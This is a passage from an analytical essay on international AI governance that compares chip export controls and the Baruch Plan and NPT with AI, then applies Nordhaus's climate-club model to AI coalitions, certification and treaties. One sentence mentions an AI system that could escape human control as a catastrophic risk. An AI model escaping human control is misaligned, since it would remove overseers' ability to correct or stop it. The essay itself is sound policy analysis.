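Belfield argues that in one respect chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each dual-use good on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies.

Suppose one willing seller is enough to supply an outsider, and each manufacturer independently has a 95% chance of obeying the rules. With *n* manufacturers, the chance that all obey is 0.95 to the power *n*.

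| Manufacturers | Chance that none defects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 6 | 74% |
| 59 | 5% |

The 95% figure is illustrative, and companies in the same country do not act independently because they answer to one government. A small manufacturer might also be unable to supply everything a buyer wanted. Still, a regime with three suppliers can fail in far fewer ways than one with 59.

Concentration also gives each supplier more power. When one of 59 manufacturers threatens to leave, the others can offer it little to stay because they would lose little, but a regime loses all control of a machine if its only manufacturer leaves. The Netherlands can therefore resist American demands over ASML's exports in a way that a minor supplier could not.

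The damage from a defection would depend on where in the supply chain it happened. A country that wants to make its own advanced chips needs design software, lithography machines and memory, among other things, so a defector at one step would not be enough if suppliers at the other steps kept their controls. A seller of finished chips could do more harm, because its customer would need none of these inputs.

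Chips give a supplier two other advantages that uranium does not. They become outdated within a few years, so a buyer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying new ones. Belfield also describes chips that would slow down or stop working unless they regularly received a signed digital approval. A supplier could then disable a smuggled shipment remotely, if engineers can make the mechanism hard to remove.

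The count of manufacturers leaves out copied model weights. A state that obtains a finished model does not have to train it again and can run it on far fewer chips than training required. Chinese developers already publish weights for models only months behind the best closed ones, so a country that failed Belfield's test could still use very capable AI. It would mainly lose the ability to train the next frontier model or to run existing ones at very large scale.

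Better algorithms are a bigger problem over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 1,600 advanced chips today would need only 16 in a little over four years. Their proposed agreement would require monitoring only above 16 chips, a number that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Belfield acknowledges that the case for these designs would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly, and that denying outsiders chips gives them a reason to improve their algorithms.

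MIRI proposes restricting the research itself. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers to find forbidden work. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The NPT, by contrast, lets members study nuclear physics freely and concentrates on materials and facilities. A regime that also policed research would need much deeper consent from its members than the NPT did.

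### Whether non-proliferation is the wrong framework

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison for three reasons. First, AI is useful throughout the economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. Second, AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as effectively as plutonium or enriched uranium, because chips get past export controls and China can learn to make them. Third, a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees, so even a second-rate system is worth having. The article favors standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which coordinate the safe use of technology that everyone may have.

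Supporters of chip controls have a fairly good reply to objections about AI's breadth. Belfield would restrict only about one in 400,000 of the chips produced, so most computing would continue as before. But the same advanced chips train both medical and dangerous models, and O'Keefe concedes that they have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Denying a country these chips would harm it much more than denying it enrichment equipment, and would probably cause more resentment.

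The objection about inputs is right that chip controls can only buy time, but it overstates how much the nuclear regime relied on scarcity. AI Frontiers calls that regime essentially an export cartel, which can work only while its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. Yet many states that could have built a bomb decided not to. Where controls only delayed a state, they gave diplomats time to offer it security guarantees and other reasons to stop. Chip controls could do the same, but only if governments used the delay to negotiate.

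AI's value rises gradually in commerce and most military uses, and a non-proliferation regime for those uses would restrict something that every state has good reason to want. A system that could escape human control, or help a small group start a pandemic, is more like a nuclear bomb, because a single one in the wrong place could be disastrous. The article accepts that superintelligence might be like this but calls the concept unproven. Aviation-style standards would suit the ordinary uses but would do little to stop a government determined to build the dangerous kind of system in secret.

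### The Baruch Plan and the argument about parity

The United States tried to control nuclear technology by agreement long before the NPT. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, and that no state be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bombs, wanted the American ones destroyed first. Baruch's plan would have required it to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States was still armed.

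Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND (2025), whose work Hatz reviews, contrast this failure with the NPT. In their account, the treaty became possible only after each superpower could devastate the other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI will come until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance in AI would look like and why restraint would benefit them.

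Their explanation is plausible, but it relies on one failure and one success, two decades apart. Other scholars in Hatz's review also blame the Baruch Plan's failure on secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics. Fairer terms might not have saved the plan. According to a note in Asterisk, Andrei Gromyko, the longtime Soviet foreign minister, wrote decades later that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his.

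Some writers conclude that rivals will bargain seriously only when they are nearly equal. One reason, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, is that a state that does not know who will win a race may accept limits as insurance against losing. As it becomes more confident of winning, it wants fewer limits, or only those that keep others out. The Baruch Plan fits that last case well, since the United States proposed it while holding a nuclear monopoly, on terms that would have preserved its advantage until the plan's final stage.

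American policy favours the opposite course. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made lasting technological dominance a national goal. Anthropic argues that a longer lead would leave time for safety work, and this argument has some theoretical support. Hatz describes a model in which Stafford and colleagues find that races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. Near-equality might make an agreement easier to reach, but it might also make the period before the agreement riskier.

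The United States and the Soviet Union did not need equal arsenals to agree on the NPT. When it opened for signature, the United States still had roughly three times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, but unlike in 1946, this advantage no longer protected American cities. The treaty is weak evidence that equal rivals will limit themselves, because it mainly restricted other countries. By the end of the Cold War, the two superpowers had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute.

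China trails the United States much further in computing power than in the quality of its models, and it is unclear which gap governments would consider decisive, so the present rivalry does not settle the matter either. The nuclear history suggests that it matters more whether each government believes it could protect itself from dangerous AI by winning the race. If a larger lead persuaded the US government that it could, the United States would have more bargaining power but less reason to accept limits on itself.

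## Drawing outsiders in with penalties and benefits: the climate club

COCOM offered the Soviet Union no way to join, and the NPT relied largely on consent. William Nordhaus's climate club would let any country join and would penalize those that stayed out. Amodei hopes his coalition will attract outsiders in a similar way, and Nordhaus's model shows how that might work and how strong the incentives would have to be.

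### Why countries leave the work to others

A country that cuts its carbon emissions pays the full cost, but most of the benefit goes to other countries. Each government therefore does best if it makes no cuts while others do. Economists call benefiting from others' cuts in this way free-riding.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, begins with a simple case. Suppose a ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide. A country with a tenth of the world economy suffers about a tenth of that damage, so if it considers only its own interests it will set a carbon price of $2.50. In general:

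carbon price chosen alone = share of world output × worldwide damage per ton

If ten countries with equal-sized economies each do this, the global carbon price will be 10% of what is needed. With economies of their actual sizes, it will be about 12%.

Voluntary treaties improve on this only slightly. Two countries both gain if they agree to count the climate damage they do to each other. But each new member raises the carbon price the group wants to charge, moving it further from what any member would choose alone. Eventually a member saves more by leaving than it loses, because the others will keep cutting emissions without it. In Nordhaus's model with identical countries, the only stable groups have two or three members.

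### A tariff on everyone outside

Nordhaus's solution is to link climate policy to trade. Members can reach the common carbon price through a tax or tradable permits, and they charge outsiders the same percentage tariff on every product. Other economists had proposed tariffs based on the carbon emitted in making each product, but these miss most emissions. The United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, for example, so such tariffs would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, estimate that carbon-based border taxes would deliver only 3.4% of what ideal worldwide carbon pricing could achieve, compared with 33–68% for a climate club.

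Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions, each of which joins or stays out according to its own economic interest. He calls a club stable if no region, or group of regions acting together, could do better by joining or leaving. To find stable clubs, his program starts with some set of members, switches a random group of regions in or out, and keeps the change if it benefits that group. It repeats this until no switch would benefit the regions making it.

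One of his examples shows the choice facing the United States when the carbon price is $25 and all other high-income countries have joined. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | US joins | US stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | +10.7 | +7.3 |
| **Total without a tariff** | **−1.2** | **+7.0** |
| Effect of a 4% tariff | +36.7 | −15.6 |
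| **Total with the tariff** | **+35.5** | **−8.6** |

The United States does better outside the club if there is no tariff, but gains $44.1 billion by joining if there is one. Most of the change comes from tariff revenue on imports from countries still outside, and that revenue would shrink as more countries joined. Even without it, the penalty would be enough to make joining the better choice, because the United States would lose $1.2 billion inside the club and $8.6 billion outside.

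Nordhaus tested four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10%. With no tariff, no region joined at any price. At $12.50 or $25 a ton, a tariff of 2% or more brought in every region. At $50, which would cut emissions by 36% if everyone joined, a 5% tariff secured more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff left some regions outside. With medium tariffs, aiming for $100 produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than aiming for $50, because most countries preferred paying the tariff to joining.

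The club struggles at high carbon prices because the cost of complying rises steeply while the tariff penalty for staying out remains the same. A country that bears a tenth of the world's climate damage must raise its carbon price from $2.50 to $25 under a low target, and from $10 to $100 under a high one.

These results also assume that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus would amend trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, and he warns that the plan could endanger the open trading system. Retaliation is a greater danger for a small club because it has less trade to threaten outsiders with. In *Tiered Climate Clubs*, Iverson (2024) calculates that an ordinary club of just the United States and the European Union would achieve 9% of the ideal emissions cut, barely more than the 7% countries would achieve separately. Iverson also notes that Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's 68% estimate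 assumes that China leads the club alongside those two. So in these models, the penalty works best when the largest rivals impose it together.

### Penalties and cheaper compliance

In *Climate Club Futures* (2021), a later study covering many periods, Nordhaus found that a club could achieve deep emissions cuts and meet the world's climate goals if clean technology also improved quickly. Countries would not make very expensive cuts just to avoid tariffs, and free-riding would continue even with cheap technology if there were no tariffs.

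The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, fits this pattern. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members unless the non-members show that they meet the same limits. Industry also developed substitutes, which made giving up the chemicals fairly cheap. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes to confine the most advanced AI research to one international body, notes that the protocol is considered the first UN treaty that every country ratified. It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the trade measures and how much from the substitutes.

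Some writers on AI cite the protocol. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, calls it an interesting precedent. Josephine Schwab, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the protocol's trade measures. She argues that the Paris climate agreement failed partly because countries could leave without penalty, and that an AI treaty should penalize countries that leave, perhaps by restricting their access to markets.

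The AI equivalent of clean technology would be cheaper ways to make systems safe and check compliance. But technical progress in AI also helps those who stay out of the club, because better algorithms make them less dependent on new chips.

### Certification and import bans for AI

The AI proposals closest to Nordhaus's club resemble it but were not modelled on it. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) base their proposal on the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and the prevention of money laundering. A new International AI Organization would certify states rather than companies. To be certified, a state would need laws that met minimum safety standards and the ability to enforce them. One possible standard would require developers to get a licence to train any model using more than a set amount of computation. Certified states would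 ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell chips to those states.

Rivals already accept this kind of condition in aviation. American regulators can bar airlines based in countries that fall short of international safety standards, and China recognises foreign pilots' licences only if they meet those standards.

Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A government that punishes a rule-breaker normally gives up trade for everyone else's benefit, so it is tempted to leave enforcement to others. Under this rule, each member would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law. A member that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk losing its own certification, and with it access to the other members' markets. Governments would then have to coordinate with one another to avoid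 punishing a rule-breaker.

Nordhaus's climate club doesn't need such a rule, because a country generally profits from charging a small tariff, whereas it earns nothing from banning an import or refusing a sale. However, the rule would make the agreement harder to launch, and if a major market left, other members might weaken the rule or abandon the scheme rather than stop trading with that market.

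The ban would also be hard to apply. Aircraft are registered in a country, but a product need not show which model helped to design it. Customs officers would have to rely on companies' records to tell whether a supplier had used a freely downloadable Chinese model.

In an appendix, Trager and colleagues conclude that the restrictions appear at first sight to comply with trade law. World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements let governments restrict trade to protect life and health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a pretext for protectionism. The agreements also have exceptions for essential security interests. A WTO panel might still ask how important the aim was, how much the measure contributed to it, how far it restricted trade, and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect restrictions based on agreed international standards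 to pass if they reduce the risks. Nordhaus's tariff needs new law because it covers all goods, however they were made. A coalition that refused to certify a state because of its political system, whatever its safety record, would find it harder to rely on the health exception and would probably have to invoke security.

MIRI's plan for a halt to superintelligence combines penalties and benefits. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer members would get technical help and pay less of the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to chips and could not sell AI services to members. The ban on sales would also protect companies inside the coalition from competitors that spent less on safety. Without that protection, those companies might lobby against joining. Belfield's proposed agreement to sell chips only to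 compliant states relies on a similar incentive.

### When a state would join

All these schemes assume that a state will join if it would lose less by complying than by being excluded. The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose advanced AI is worth 100 units a year to a state, and complying with the rules would reduce its gains by 30 units. If excluded, the state would lose a share of the 100 units equal to the share of its chips that come from members.

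| Share of chips bought from members | Loss from exclusion | Cost of complying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 30 | Join |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | Join |
| 20% | 20 | 30 | Stay out |

Members can persuade the last state to join without a harsher penalty by offering it benefits worth 15 units, which reduce its net loss from complying to 15 units.

Suppose there is also a rival that makes some of its own chips. It would lose 50 units by complying, because it would have to admit inspectors to its best laboratories and give up the chance of overtaking the members. While it still buys 60% of its chips from members, it would lose 60 units if excluded, so it joins. But if it can retaliate by withholding minerals that members need, and believes there is an even chance that they would then lift the ban, its expected loss from exclusion falls to 30 units and it stays out. Once its own factories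 have reduced its purchases from members to 25% of its chips, it would stay out even if it were certain the ban would last.

The rival can also change other states' choices. If the rival sold the state in the middle row half of the chips it now buys from members, that state would lose only 25 from exclusion and would leave. China now makes too few chips to supply many other countries, so this is a future danger. The example also suggests that members should offer terms early, because their bargaining power shrinks as the rival builds factories.

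Some benefits of membership also weaken the penalty of exclusion. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty, treats sales of chipmaking equipment to members more cautiously than sales of chips. A country could join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw, and exclusion would then do it much less harm.

### How far the climate model fits AI

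The climate club is a better model for AI safety rules than for a race to lead in AI. Everyone benefits when a country cuts emissions, and everyone would benefit if governments stopped developers from releasing a model that could help someone start a pandemic. A state that let its developers cut corners on safety would free-ride on the caution of others, and a penalty could correct that.

Nordhaus found that every region would prefer a club with modest carbon prices to no club, even if it stayed out and paid the tariff, because it would gain more from the members' emissions cuts than it lost in trade. A lead in AI, by contrast, mainly benefits the country that holds it, so states shut out of a coalition that sought military superiority would get no such compensation. Amodei's coalition would pursue both safety and superiority, so outsiders could reasonably wonder which of the two the penalties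 were meant to serve.

The incentive to cheat also differs, because a country that free-rides on climate policy saves money, while one that broke a limit on AI might gain a decisive advantage. The penalty would have to outweigh that advantage, which makes the problem more like Nordhaus's $100 carbon price than his $25 one. His model also treats every ton of carbon as equally harmful, so a club that covers most emissions solves most of the problem. He acknowledges that a catastrophic threshold would create different problems for stability. If one dangerous AI system could cause a catastrophe, a limit that covered nearly every developer might still fail.

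Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a single outsider could unsettle such a limit. NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computation used in training, and a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips to reach the cap. Finke would let members withdraw at four months' notice so that they could stay ahead of the outsider, because the fastest any frontier data centre has been built is about four months. MIRI would instead give a departing member 12 months, during which it must help neutralise its large chip clusters. A short notice period reassures governments that fear being overtaken, but it makes the agreement easier to leave.

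A tariff is more flexible than a chip ban, because members can raise it from 2% to 5% and see who joins. A tariff also hurts the outsider's exporters, whereas a chip ban hurts the members' own exporters and gives the outsider's chipmakers a home market without foreign competition. Governments can soften the ban by selling older chips, but that gives the outsider some of the computing power they want to deny it.

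Leakage also does more damage in AI. When a carbon price drives a steel mill abroad, the emissions move with it and the club loses part of its benefit. Copying a model's weights spreads the capability instead of moving it, and no tariff can reverse that. Researchers can also take their knowledge to countries outside an agreement. MIRI proposes that members make it illegal for their citizens to help with banned research anywhere, but enforcing that abroad would depend largely on intelligence and arrests.

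The climate club admits any country that adopts the carbon price. Amodei would require members to adopt safety measures and also to renounce AI-powered repression at home. The Chinese government might accept safety inspections if they restored its access to chips, but it is much less likely to change how it governs. If safety measures alone could never earn it admission, the penalty would give it no reason to adopt them and would function only as a denial regime, like COCOM.

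### Who writes the rules

Critics of climate clubs object that rich countries would set terms that poorer ones would have to obey. Nordhaus estimates that, with worldwide damage of $25 a ton and trade effects left out, the European Union would do best with a common carbon price of $38, the United States with $28, China with $14 and South Africa with $9. A country breaks even at roughly twice its preferred price, so a club that adopted the European figure would leave China and South Africa worse off than if nobody charged for carbon. Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries until their incomes rose.

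Iverson answers the charge of "neocolonial bullying" by arguing that someone has to apply pressure to overcome free-riding, and that the largest economies are best placed to do it. In Iverson's version, the United States and the European Union would ask other countries for a carbon price only 43% as high as their own, just low enough to avoid a trade war. That would achieve about a third of the ideal emissions cut, and the countries under pressure would gain the most because they would avoid climate damage at lower cost. A similar AI club could ask less of states that train no advanced models. But Iverson's defence works only if the pressure protects the people it falls on, which might be true of rules against dangerous models but not of chip controls meant to preserve a lead.

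Another reply is to pay countries to join. Nordhaus leaves payments out of his model because members could argue endlessly over how to divide them. For example, if three countries agree to split 300 units equally, two of them can instead agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. In Dutta and Mateen's (2025) model, however, payments make the club larger. Without them, it has at most three members. When members can pay outsiders, it grows to half of all countries, and when outsiders can contribute too, every country can end up inside. This supports AI proposals to share computing power and expertise, though a payment may not persuade a government that expects to win the race.

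Payments do not give poorer countries a vote, but Trager and colleagues would put states without leading AI industries on their organisation's board. Its staff would also monitor companies for governments that could not afford to. They accept that a club of aligned countries would be quicker to set up and that its members would trust one another with more information, but they think other countries would see it as less legitimate and fewer of them would comply. As a compromise, they propose starting a small group while negotiating with all countries, partly because the prospect of a club might push the wider talks towards agreement. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that although a small club makes decisions more easily, it may find it harder to enlist other countries later.
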